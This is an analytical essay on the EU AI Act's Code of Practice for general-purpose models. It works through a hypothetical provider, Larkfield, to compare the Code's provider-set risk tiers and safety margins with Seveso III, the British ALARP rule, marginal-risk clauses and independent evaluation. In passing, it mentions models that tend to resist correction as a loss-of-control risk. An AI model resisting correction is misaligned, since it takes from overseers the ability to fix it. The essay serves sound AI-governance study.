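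However, a regulator can supervise a company's management only if it can see how the company is managed, and the Code is weaker on this. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies limited visibility into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk, both before and after release. A Framework that describes a provider's processes at a "high level", as the Code allows, does little to change this. If Larkfield wrote that staff will pass worrying results to senior management promptly, the Office would not know whether that meant within an hour or within a month, or whether staff had ever done it.

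### One argument in two documents

If the Framework sets the rules and the Model Report records how the provider applied them to one model, neither document contains the whole argument for safety. Larkfield's argument about cyber offence has three steps:

1. Any model that would complete fewer than ten of the 40 hacking tasks, even after a margin of four is added to its score, poses an acceptable risk without special safeguards.
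2. The new model completed two tasks, and two plus four is less than ten.
3. The new model therefore poses an acceptable risk without special safeguards.

The first step is a general claim about every model Larkfield might build, and testing one model cannot establish it. Larkfield would need evidence about attackers, for example that people with access to weaker models had gained little from them in realistic attacks. Under Measure 4.1, this reasoning goes in the Framework. The second step is a claim about one model, and it belongs in the Model Report with the test results. A reader would need the Framework to learn why the line is there and the Model Report to learn which side of it the model is on.

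The division is less clean than the three steps suggest. A provider adds its safety margin when it applies the criteria and must give the details in the Model Report, so part of the reasoning about uncertainty appears there. Larkfield might reasonably use a wider margin for a model that its testers had only a week to examine. If a model reached the ten-task line, the Framework would outline the required safeguards, and Larkfield would then have to show in the report that they worked on that model.

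The provider must also argue that the overall risk is acceptable. Suppose a model scored just below Larkfield's lines for cyber offence, biological weapons and manipulation. Each result would be acceptable on its own, but someone planning an attack might combine the abilities, for instance by using hacking to steal laboratory data. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to justify in the Framework how the criteria deal with the overall risk as well. Without a rule for overall risk, Larkfield could not reach the Model Report's conclusion, however carefully it had applied the three lines.

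There can also be a gap between the documents when a new model differs from the ones the provider had in mind. Larkfield may have chosen its line when models worked on one task at a time. Its next model might run for days and divide an attack among hundreds of copies of itself, so a score of two could mean something quite different. Measure 7.2 calls for a justification of why this particular model's risks are acceptable, so Larkfield should explain why the old line still applies. But a busy team could easily treat the Framework as settled and report only the score.

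This division is compatible with the safety-case view, on which the Framework, the Model Report and the provider's other records are parts of one case. The two views differ on what these documents are for. In a safety case, they serve to convince a reader that one system is safe. In a management system, the Framework gives staff rules to work by, so they would need it even if nobody outside the company read it.

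### The Seveso rules for chemical sites

EU law already divides safety paperwork in a similar way for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The Seveso rules take their name from an Italian town that a chemical accident contaminated in 1976. The current version is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III. It requires three things:

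- The operator must draw up a written major-accident prevention policy, setting out its aims, the role and responsibility of management, and a commitment to keep improving.
- It must put the policy into practice through a safety management system in proportion to the site's hazards and complexity.
- If the site is in the upper tier, the more hazardous of two classes, it must also write a safety report.

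The Framework resembles the prevention policy, and Commitments 8 and 9 cover part of what the management system does. The table also includes the defence safety case described earlier, as an example of a classic safety case.

| | Seveso III | The Code | Defence safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Prevention policy and, for upper-tier sites, a safety report | Framework and Model Report | Safety case, summarised in Safety Case Reports |
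| Author | The site's operator | The signatory | The project team |
| Subject | One site | The Framework covers all the provider's models with systemic risk, and the Model Report usually covers one | One system, in a stated use and setting |
| When | For a new site, before operation begins | Framework at least two weeks before release, and Model Report by release, with some delay possible | From first concept until the system goes out of service, with a report at each major milestone |
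| Who examines it | A national authority examines the safety report | The AI Office receives both documents but need not examine either before release | Independent reviewers "where necessary", and a regulator if the system needs outside permission |

The most useful difference is what the last document must prove. Under Article 10 of Seveso III, the safety report must demonstrate both that the operator has put its prevention policy and management system into effect, and that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures. The report must also contain information on the management system. An inspector can therefore read in one document how the company manages safety and what this has achieved at the site. British offshore safety cases also cover the management system and the hazards together.

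The Code does not require a provider to show in its Model Report that it has followed its Framework. The provider has to describe its processes, results and safeguards, and how it reached its decision, and these descriptions would reveal some failures to follow the Framework. But Larkfield could file a complete report without mentioning that it had left the post of chief risk officer vacant. If the drafters had copied Article 10, the annual check on adherence would have been part of the argument the AI Office sees.

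Seveso III also shows that a management system can exist without a report, since operators of lower-tier sites need a prevention policy but not a safety report. Similarly, a company's Framework under the Code must take into account models that the company uses only internally, although those models need no Model Report. On the third view, these models fall under a lighter version of the same regime, whereas if the Model Report is meant to be the safety case, they have no safety case.

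### What the split gains and risks

A chemical site stays where it is, so one report can describe both the site and the people who run it. An AI company may release several models a year, and would waste effort by defending the same rules each time. Larkfield can argue for its ten-task line once and then rely on that argument in every report. This also helps the AI Office, since reading one Framework carefully helps it check many reports, and it can more easily compare a company's models over time if the company applies the same line to all of them.

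A mistake in the Framework spreads to every report that relies on it. Suppose Larkfield's 40 tasks all involve breaking into a single computer, whereas serious attackers have to move through whole networks. Larkfield could release three models, apply its rule correctly in each report, and still be wrong each time. The reports would agree with one another, which might look reassuring. If three teams had each had to write a separate safety case, they would have had three chances to notice the problem, although teams in the same company often share assumptions.

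Larkfield could also fix the rule for every model with one correction, and the annual assessment gives it an occasion to do so. The Code requires a provider to update a Model Report when something materially undermines its justification, and finding out that the hacking tasks measured the wrong thing would surely qualify. But the Code does not expressly require a provider to reopen existing reports after changing the Framework. Larkfield would have to notice for itself that the finding affects those reports, and by then the models they cover might be old and of little interest to the people working on the next one.

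A provider could also weaken its rules shortly before a release. The Code sets the two-week limit for confirming the Framework but does not repeat it for updates, which only have to reach the AI Office within five business days of being confirmed. As the measures are worded, Larkfield could raise its line from ten tasks to fifteen the day before a launch, release a model that the old rule would have held back, and send the new Framework the following week. It would have to explain the change in the log and justify the new line, but the Office would read that justification after the release, when it may also be reading the Model Report.

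### Where the three views part

The third view describes the structure of the chapter better than the others. It explains Measure 7.2 less well, because a provider that only had to maintain its management system would not need to defend each model to a regulator. All three views are consistent with requiring a provider to justify its decision, hand over its results and maintain a Framework. They differ on four points.

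The first is the standard of acceptability. If the reports are safety cases, the AI Office needs a standard for judging the argument, and it matters a great deal that the provider writes that standard itself. If they are disclosure documents, it may be enough to know which standard the provider used. If the Code is a safety management system, the standard matters even more than in a single safety case, because the same criteria apply to every model.

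The views also differ on independent checking. A safety case needs someone to test its reasoning, and a disclosure needs someone to confirm that it is accurate and complete. An auditor of a management system would spend less time on those checks and more on the company's records and staff, to find out whether the company ran its tests and who acted on the results.

Third, how the regulator should respond to a poor report depends on what the report is. It makes sense to reject the argument if the report is a safety case, and to demand the missing information if it is a disclosure. If the report is the product of a badly run system, sending it back would achieve little unless the company also changed how it worked.

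The last is what providers do in practice. Larkfield could write any of the three kinds of document under the same headings, so the text of the Code cannot show which kind real providers write. Reports whose reasoning a sceptic could follow would support the first view, and long lists of test results would support the second. Support for the third would have to come from outside the reports, from evidence that companies had followed their Frameworks when doing so delayed a launch.

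## Who decides what risk is acceptable, compared with ALARP

Every version of Larkfield's argument so far has relied on a risk threshold that Larkfield set itself. Commitment 4 of the Code specifies how a provider must set and apply such thresholds, but the provider decides how much risk is too much. British safety law gives companies less freedom. Under ALARP, a company that is already within the regulator's limits must still reduce a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. One rule can require a safeguard that the other does not.

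### Tiers and other criteria

Under Measure 4.1 of the final text by Samwald and colleagues, the provider normally has to define systemic risk tiers for each risk on its list. A tier must be measurable and refer to what the model can do. "The model solves at least 50 of 100 laboratory problems" would meet both conditions, but "the model is good at biology" would not be measurable. The provider may use other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk, in addition to capabilities but not instead of them. This requirement suits hacking, which is easy to test with a score, better than loss of control, which depends at least as much on whether a model tends to resist correction as on whether it could.

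The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a new Larkfield model passed the highest tier in the Framework, the company would have to add a higher one and outline the safeguards a model would need there. But the Code does not require any tier at which the provider must stop, so Larkfield could keep adding tiers, each with its own safeguards, for as long as its models improved.

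The provider must use tiers for the four specified risks, but it may use other criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable. For example, if Larkfield found that its model could threaten privacy on a large scale, it might decide that this risk is acceptable as long as the model reveals personal data in fewer than one in a million conversations.

Reaching a tier does not in itself make a risk unacceptable. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave the example of an "if-then" requirement that a provider must have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain capability. Tiers in the final text usually work the same way. The provider has to describe how it uses the tiers to reach a decision, and justify how this "ensures" that the risks are acceptable.

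The provider has to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and whether the overall risk is. Suppose Larkfield put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.5 per cent for each of the four specified risks. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be almost 2 per cent, and a company that accepted the first figure might not accept the second. The Code does not explain how to combine the risks, and a provider that rated each of them "moderate" could not calculate the combined chance.

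Measure 4.2 lets the provider proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and it also applies when the provider can reasonably foresee that they will become unacceptable. Larkfield could not release a model on Monday if it could reasonably foresee that an upgrade planned for Friday would take the model past Larkfield's own limits. It would have to add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict access to, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

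### A safety margin in numbers

The provider may not simply compare a test score with a tier. It has to add a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and takes account of three sources of uncertainty:

- **The sources of the risk.** The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** Testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong in the past.
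- **The safeguards.** People may get round them or switch them off.

Suppose Larkfield's Framework has a tier for biological weapons that starts at a score of 50 on a 100-point test, and the company's new model scores 38. Because the testers had only two weeks, the company adds ten points for abilities they may have missed. It adds another six because it expects users to get more out of the model over the next six months with better tools. The total is 54, so the model counts as having reached the tier, and Larkfield has to put that tier's safeguards in place before release.

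Larkfield chose every number in this calculation. If it had added margins of seven and four points instead, the total would have been 49 and the model would have needed no special safeguards. Either pair of margins allows for the same uncertainties, and a reader who saw only one pair would have little reason to object. Larkfield could also have started the tier at 60, or picked a harder test on which the model scored 25.

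Larkfield could better defend its margin with its own record, since the Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Suppose its last three models scored 7, 11 and 12 points higher some months after release than in the tests before release. The ten-point allowance equals the average of these increases but would have been too small for two of the three models. An allowance of 12 would take the new model to exactly 50 before Larkfield had added anything for future tools. The Code does not specify whether a provider should plan for the average error or the worst one.

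The third source of uncertainty doesn't appear in the sum because it matters only once the provider relies on safeguards. If Larkfield's filter stopped 99 per cent of dangerous requests in testing, the company might assume it would stop only 90 per cent in use. With that allowance of nine percentage points, ten times as many dangerous requests would get through.

### The British rule

ALARP goes back to an English mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner died when an underground roadway collapsed at a place where the Board had not supported it. Mining law required the Board to keep its roadways secure unless that was not reasonably practicable. The Board lost in the Court of Appeal, where Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner has a defence only if there is a "gross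 disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice, and must make this calculation before any accident.

The judgment gives extra weight to safety and requires the company to prove that it has done enough. Parliament kept both features in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which an employer accused of failing in its duty has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

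*Edwards* did not set an upper limit on risk. HSE, the workplace safety regulator, added limits later, first for nuclear power stations in 1988 and then for hazards in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE divides risks into three bands:

- **Unacceptable.** A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who bears the risk for the benefit of society. HSE will not normally allow the activity, whatever its benefits.
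- **Tolerable.** Below those limits, people may put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, as long as the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable.** Below about 1 in a million, HSE does not usually press for more, although the legal duty still applies.

HSE proposed treating the risk of a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

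These figures are guidance, and a court could disagree with them, but a company cannot choose its own limits the way a signatory of the Code can.

Engineers often apply the test of gross disproportion with a disproportion factor. A company can refuse a safeguard only if its cost is more than its benefit multiplied by this factor. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor but expects it to rise with the risk. For the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. British nuclear inspectors have since used these figures as a starting point.

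### One safeguard under both rules

Suppose Larkfield estimates a 0.4 per cent chance each year that someone will use its model to cause 20 billion euros of harm. It could hire specialists to review suspicious biology requests for 60 million euros a year, and it expects this to cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The reviewers would then reduce the expected yearly harm from 80 million euros to 40 million, a benefit of 40 million euros a year.

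Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, Larkfield should not hire them, because the cost would exceed the benefit by 20 million. Under ALARP with a factor of 3, it could refuse only if they cost more than 120 million, so it would have to hire them.

Larkfield would then have to consider the next safeguard. Suppose a stricter system for checking customers' identities would cost 90 million euros a year and cut the remaining chance from 0.2 to 0.15 per cent, a reduction worth 10 million euros a year. Whether Larkfield has to adopt it depends on the factor by which a safeguard's cost may exceed its benefit.

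| Disproportion factor | Reviewers (worth 40 million, cost 60 million) | Identity checks (worth 10 million, cost 90 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | Not required | Not required |
| 2 | Required | Not required |
| 3 | Required | Not required |
| 10 | Required | Required |

Under the Code, Larkfield would first determine which tier the model had reached. If the score plus the margin was below 50, or if the existing filter was the safeguard its Framework named for that tier, the risk would already meet its criteria. Larkfield could then turn down the reviewers without working out what they were worth, and would not have to mention them in its Model Report. It would have to report the risk estimate of 0.4 per cent, but an estimate in words, such as "low", would also satisfy the Code.

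Under a tier rule, a provider may stop adding safeguards once its risk falls within an acceptable tier, whereas ALARP requires it to look for further safeguards and explain why it has not adopted them. A provider could set its tiers so strictly that ALARP would add little, but the Code does not require it to.

HSE's limits would matter even more here than its factors. If the harm included 50 or more deaths in one event, a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500, would be ten times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. Under that limit, Larkfield could not release the model even with the reviewers in place, and cost would be irrelevant. HSE had industrial sites in mind, so applying its figure to a model with users all over the world is questionable. The comparison still shows that a company could meet its own criteria while far exceeding the risk a regulator would tolerate.

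However, ALARP also depends on the company's numbers. If Larkfield's staff had put the original chance at 0.1 per cent and again expected the reviewers to halve it, the reviewers would be worth only 10 million euros a year. Their 60 million cost would be more than three times that, so at a factor of 3 Larkfield could refuse to hire them. A provider that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can skew its probability estimate under ALARP as easily as its margin under the Code. In Britain, the main protections against this are that HSE and the courts can reject the estimate and that the company bears the burden of proof.

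### From "intolerable" to "acceptable"

The first draft of the Code was closer to the British model. Sub-Measure 9.3 asked providers to sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into tiers of severity, with at least one tier where the risk would be "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". Under Measure 12, the safeguards for each tier had to keep systemic risks below an intolerable level. The Framework also had to describe how the provider would minimise risk "beyond that". ALARP has the same basic structure of a limit and a duty to keep reducing risk below it, but the draft did not explain how far providers had to reduce the risk.

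The provider would still have set the limit. The drafters evidently hoped for more uniform limits, because they asked respondents whether a standard or consensus on the tiers was already forming. HSE considers cost only once a risk is below the upper limit, whereas the draft's cost-benefit exception applied even to a model that had met the provider's own conditions for stopping.

The second draft required a provider to show that the risk was below a level the provider called unacceptable. The final text requires providers to ensure that risks are "acceptable", and it drops the duty to minimise them, which was the only requirement that applied below that level. The new word did not lower the permitted risk, because the Code treats a risk as acceptable if it meets the provider's own criteria. HSE uses the word more strictly. It calls a risk tolerable if people put up with it for the sake of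 the benefits, and broadly acceptable if it is small enough that HSE seldom asks for more to be done.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Article 9(5) requires the provider's measures to be such that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Commitment 4 also requires a judgement on each risk and on the overall risk, so the drafters may have had Article 9 in mind, although they cite only Article 55(1) as the commitment's legal basis.

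Article 9(5) goes further than the Code by also requiring the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, since it has no exception for cost. But another paragraph limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably deal with through design, development or adequate technical information. Even so, once the postponed rules apply, a company selling recruitment software will have an express duty to keep reducing a risk, while the Code places no such duty on a signatory releasing one of the world's most capable models.

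### Whether the Code pushes risk lower anyway

Defenders of the Code could reply that "appropriate" and "state of the art" have much the same effect as ALARP. Providers must implement appropriate safeguards, and according to one of the Code's recitals, that will often mean at least the state of the art. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A safeguard that met this standard in 2025 might not meet it two years later, so Larkfield could have to improve its filter even if its model and tiers had stayed the same.

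The recital's narrow exception covers only risks that a simpler method can conclusively rule out. A score below a tier is much weaker evidence than that, so on this reading Larkfield could not drop to second-rate safeguards merely because its model scored 38.

The definition of "appropriate" weakens the argument, though. A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and the stated purpose of Commitment 5's safety mitigations is to ensure that the risks are acceptable. If the filter already achieves that by Larkfield's criteria, the reviewers are not necessary. Larkfield could also point out that the recital applies "often", not always.

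The Code is also more demanding about finding risks than about reducing them. Its measures on testing, risk modelling and risk estimation each require at least state-of-the-art methods. Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, requires safeguards that are appropriate and robust enough to withstand attempts to get round them, but it does not mention the state of the art. Only the recital suggests that providers may have to use the best available protection.

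HSE's everyday practice is closer to the Code than the calculations above suggest. Its inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with "relevant good practice" for that kind of hazard, and seldom start with a disproportion factor. They generally look at costs and benefits in detail only where there is no established practice or the hazard is complex or new. An AI Office that read "appropriate" generously could likewise list the safeguards that leading providers use for a given risk and ask Larkfield why it lacked one of them.

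HSE and the Code differ in who defines good practice. HSE relies on standards that it has itself recognised as satisfying the law, even if an industry body wrote them. The Code defines best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk, a handful of companies, as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. If none of them reviewed suspicious biology requests, Larkfield would be following best practice by not doing so either. The Code aims beyond best practice in many places, but somebody would have to show that a better safeguard existed at the forefront of the field, and the Code does not give that job to anyone in particular.

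### ALARP without reliable probabilities

Larkfield has no accident record to support its figure of 0.4 per cent. An oil company can estimate the chance of a fire from decades of accidents on many platforms, but nobody has comparable data on people using AI models to build biological weapons. If the true chance could be anywhere between 0.04 and 4 per cent, and the reviewers halve it, they could be worth anywhere from 4 million to 400 million euros a year. At a factor of 3, Larkfield could refuse to hire the reviewers at the lower end of that range but would have to hire them at the higher end.

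The best argument for tiers is that Larkfield can measure how many laboratory problems its model solves, and anyone with access can repeat the test. But choosing where a tier starts still requires a judgement about probability. To justify starting it at 50, Larkfield has to explain why a model that scores 45 would be unlikely to help an attacker, without putting a number on "unlikely". With the 0.4 per cent, a critic at least has a specific figure to dispute.

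Working backwards from a safeguard's cost can also make ALARP less sensitive to the estimate of risk. With a factor of 3, 60 million euros is worth spending if it prevents at least 20 million euros of expected harm. For a harm of 20 billion euros, that means cutting the yearly chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. Larkfield would then need to know whether the reviewers prevent at least one disaster of this size per thousand years of operation, on average, rather than whether the yearly chance is 0.4 per cent. Experts might still disagree, but the question is narrower, and some safeguards would clearly pass or fail whichever estimate was used.

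*Edwards* did not require a calculation in money, and a company can apply ALARP without one. It can list the safeguards it could add and give its reason for leaving out each one. A regulator can check reasons such as "we could find no vendor able to do this" or "it would slow every answer by a minute" without a probability estimate. Under the Code, a provider explains its safeguards and their limits, but not why it rejected others.

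HSE's 2001 guidance calls for precaution where there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, but too much uncertainty to assess it with confidence. A recital in the Code similarly recognises the precautionary principle, "particularly" for risks that cannot be completely assessed from the available data. Its only specific consequence is that providers should take current trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks. It does not call for a lower line or a wider margin when a provider knows less. The rule on margins could support that, since an appropriate margin should grow with the uncertainty, but Larkfield would again decide by how much.

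### A cost test in European law

In 2005, the European Commission took the United Kingdom to the Court of Justice of the European Union over ALARP. The EU's 1989 directive on safety at work obliges employers to ensure the safety of workers "in every aspect related to the work", and lets member states limit employers' responsibility only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. British law requires employers to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission argued that this breached the directive by letting employers escape responsibility if they showed that a precaution would have cost too much.

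The Court dismissed *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05) in June 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault. The Court did not endorse ALARP, because it decided largely on the Commission's failure to prove that the British wording broke EU law.

The 2007 judgment concerns employers and their workers, so it does not settle what Article 55 of the AI Act requires. It does suggest that a duty in EU law can be compatible with a national test of cost even if the duty does not mention cost. Article 55(1) does not mention cost either. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The AI Office could read "mitigate" as requiring any further reduction in risk that is not grossly expensive. That reading would not contradict the judgment, but the judgment does not require it. Providers could answer that Article 56 calls for measures proportionate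 to the risks, and that they have signed a Code whose test is acceptability.

The Commission complained in 2005 that the British rule required too little of employers, but the same rule would require more of AI model providers than the Code that the Commission endorsed in 2025. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with Article 55, so the obvious test case would be a signatory that had met its own criteria but turned down a cheap and effective safeguard.

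### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies' Frameworks let them relax their risk limits after setting them. Under a marginal-risk clause, a provider may consider releasing unsafe models if its competitors are advancing capabilities by doing so. OpenAI adopted such a clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risk landscape has changed and publicly announcing the adjustment.

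The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises the Office's own record of the meeting, the Office told signatories that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) gives the same position more briefly. Neither summary explains what would count as exceptional.

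Digital Magazin (2026), a German trade publication that dates the record to 3 August 2026, reports that a provider would have to document which competing model it was using as its reference and which checks it would still carry out. It adds that the Office might reject this evidence and has not yet presented a final method for judging it. The other two summaries mention none of this, so it may be the magazine's interpretation.

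The clauses are hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which allows a provider to proceed only if the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable and has no exception for competition. The Code gives no weight to one argument a provider might make for its clause, that it will lose customers or influence if it holds back while others do not. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

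A provider could also argue that attackers already have a rival's model, so its own adds little risk. The Code leaves some room for this argument. It defines the specified risks partly as "significantly lowering" the barriers for attackers, and a new model can't lower a barrier much if another model has already removed it. The Code also suggests that providers study the capabilities of other models on the market.

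The second argument would also carry some weight under ALARP, because a safeguard is worth less if attackers can switch to another model. But the reviewers cost 60 million euros, so at a factor of 3 Larkfield would have to hire them as long as they were worth at least 20 million, half their original value. To refuse, it would have to show that more than half of the harm they prevent would happen anyway through the rival's model, not just that the rival's model exists.

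Digital Magazin warns that every exception could start a race to the bottom, with each provider citing the others. Larkfield might relax its rules because of a rival's model, and the rival might later cite Larkfield's model to justify leaving its own unchanged. Each step could look marginal even though the two companies together had made attacks much easier. Unlike ALARP or a marginal-risk clause, a tier based on the model's own score avoids this problem, because the score doesn't depend on what anyone else has released.

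The argument could also stop holding if the rival repaired its safeguards or withdrew its model. Attackers would then have more reason to use Larkfield's model, and its risk would rise even though the model had not changed. Under Measure 7.2, Larkfield should list that possibility among the conditions that would invalidate its justification. It would then have to monitor the rival's safeguards for as long as its own model stayed on the market.

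## Who checks the justification before release

A provider chooses its own tiers, margins and probability estimates, so it matters whether anyone with no stake in releasing the model tries to find fault with them. The Code usually requires outsiders to test the model before release. Outsiders also sometimes review the provider's security and can keep studying the model after release, but none of them has to read the provider's argument that the risks are acceptable.

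### When outsiders must test the model

Under Appendix 3.5 of the final text by Samwald and colleagues, a provider must test its model in-house and also have independent external evaluators test it. This applies to each systemic risk separately, so Larkfield might hire one organisation that knows about hacking and another that knows about biological weapons. The external tests are part of the full assessment, so they must happen before release.

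A provider can go without evaluators for a risk if its model is similarly safe or safer on that risk, or if the provider searched early, promptly notified the evaluators it had identified, and still failed to appoint a qualified one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Together these periods take 40 business days, so to release its model on 1 June 2027, Larkfield would have to open its call by 6 April, or earlier if it needed time to choose an evaluator or agree a contract.

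A provider whose search failed must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The obvious way is to widen the safety margin, but the Code does not specify by how much. Larkfield's model completed two hacking tasks and the company's threshold is ten, so Larkfield could widen its margin from four tasks to seven and still release the model without special safeguards.

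The exception for a failed search depends on how hard the provider looked and does not mention the terms it offered. Suppose Larkfield finds two qualified organisations through its call, and both decline because Larkfield insists on approving everything they publish. Larkfield has searched early, notified both and appointed nobody. The AI Office could object that an evaluator working on those terms would not have been independent, so Larkfield never made a proper offer. But Larkfield writes the account of the search in its Model Report, and the Office would have to learn from someone else why the organisations declined.

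### Qualifications and independence

Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of running model evaluations and sound information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of suitable backgrounds for any testing team, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. The provider must give evaluators enough time, information and computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These requirements equip evaluators to test a model, but they do not include experience of judging safety arguments.

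Independence is harder to establish, because the provider chooses the evaluators and often pays them. The Code's glossary rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and requires that evaluators be free from the provider's control when they reach conclusions. If every fee counted as financial dependence, only evaluators with their own funding could qualify. It would be more workable to count a fee as dependence only if the evaluator could not afford to lose the client, but the Code does not settle which reading is right.

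The AI Office has begun to consider what providers' evaluators should have to show. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop on the question. The Office selected 20 organisations for their experience of evaluating models or their published work on the subject, and 19 took part on 15 July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Participants made suggestions on clarifying the scoring and on the criteria for financial and management independence.

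The Office published its answers on 21 October 2026 but described them as its current views, which may change as the field develops. So a provider that hires an evaluator now can't be sure the Office will accept the same one for its next model. The proposal also covers only evaluators that providers hire. The call for participants excluded the Act's scientific panel and the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

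### Evaluators' reports and security reviews

The AI Office learns what the evaluators found mainly through the provider. Measure 7.4 requires the provider to attach the evaluators' reports only if they exist, and Appendix 3.5 does not require an evaluator to write one. Confidentiality terms in the evaluator's contract can also prevent a report from being attached. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Sending a report privately to a regulator is not publication, but a broadly worded contract could prevent that too.

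Under Measure 7.3, the provider may have its evaluators tell the Office directly about their access and resources when it submits the Model Report, instead of describing these itself. An evaluator that had only four days for its work could then tell the Office so. But the provider decides whether its evaluators report directly.

The rules on security reviews are looser. Appendix 4.5 calls for outsiders to validate a provider's security "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider judges whether it is. If Larkfield considers its security team good enough, it needs no outside review. Measure 7.4 would not require it to explain why there was none, although it would require an explanation if no outsider had tested the model. The provider must still arrange frequent attempts to break into its systems, as appropriate to the risk, but its own employees may carry them out.

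### Access after release

Outside researchers get another chance to evaluate the model after release. Unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer, Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must publish its criteria for assessing evaluators' applications.

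These evaluators have better protection than those who work before release. The provider may not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they don't, for example, misuse confidential user data or make threats. It also can't delay publication beyond 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the danger.

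Suppose a university team finds that Larkfield's model can move through whole company networks, an ability that none of the 40 hacking tasks tests. The finding could undermine Larkfield's justification for releasing the model and oblige Larkfield to update the Model Report. But the team could not tell which part of the justification had failed, because it would not have seen the full report, and it would have found the problem only after the release.

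### Testing the argument

Sectors that use safety cases commonly have an independent safety assessor, who tests the safety argument, whereas an evaluator tests the model. EU rail law, for example, requires a company that plans a significant change to the railway, such as a new signalling system, to have an independent body assess how it managed the risks (Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013). The assessors study the company's documents and safety processes, then judge whether it applied the required method suitably and whether the results are sound.

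The assessors put their conclusions in a safety assessment report. The company decides how to respond, but it has to justify and record any disagreement, which gives the assessors influence even though they cannot veto the change. The company must then declare in writing that it has controlled every identified hazard to an acceptable level. A rail authority may also have to authorise the change.

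For Larkfield, an evaluator might repeat the 40 hacking tasks, add some of its own, and confirm that the model is weak at hacking. An assessor would ask why ten tasks is the right threshold, whether the tasks resemble what attackers do, and why the justification does not mention the model's progress through the simulated network. The evaluator may have no opinion on these questions, because Appendix 3.5 does not entitle it to see the draft report and its work may well be over before Larkfield has written the justification.

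In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, called it "very difficult" to ensure that test results show much beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair of one of the working groups that wrote the safety chapter, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. If so, confirming a score does little to show that a model's risk is acceptable, and the reasoning from the score to that conclusion needs more scrutiny than the score itself.

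| Part of the checking | Who has to do it before release under the Code |
|---|---|
| Test the model independently | External evaluators, unless an exception applies |
| Review protection against theft of the model | Outside security reviewers, if the provider's own expertise is inadequate |
| Judge whether the company's risk management is adequate | Internal auditors or similar, with outside help "as appropriate" |
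| Challenge the tiers and safety margins | Nobody outside the provider |
| Judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Nobody outside the provider |
| Record objections to the argument and the provider's answers | Nobody |

An outside auditor hired to advise the board could look at the last three items, but the provider decides whether to hire one and what to ask. The AI Office can also examine the argument and run its own evaluations, but it need not do either before release.

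The first draft came closer to having an assessor, because it called for a review of the report itself. The drafters may have dropped the idea because providers feared pre-approval. But an assessor on the rail model approves nothing, so the Code could have required one without letting anyone block releases. A better objection is that few people have experience of both AI models and the ways that safety arguments go wrong, and an assessor would need to understand both.

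Appointing an assessor would not be enough either. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had signed off the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

### Embedded evaluators

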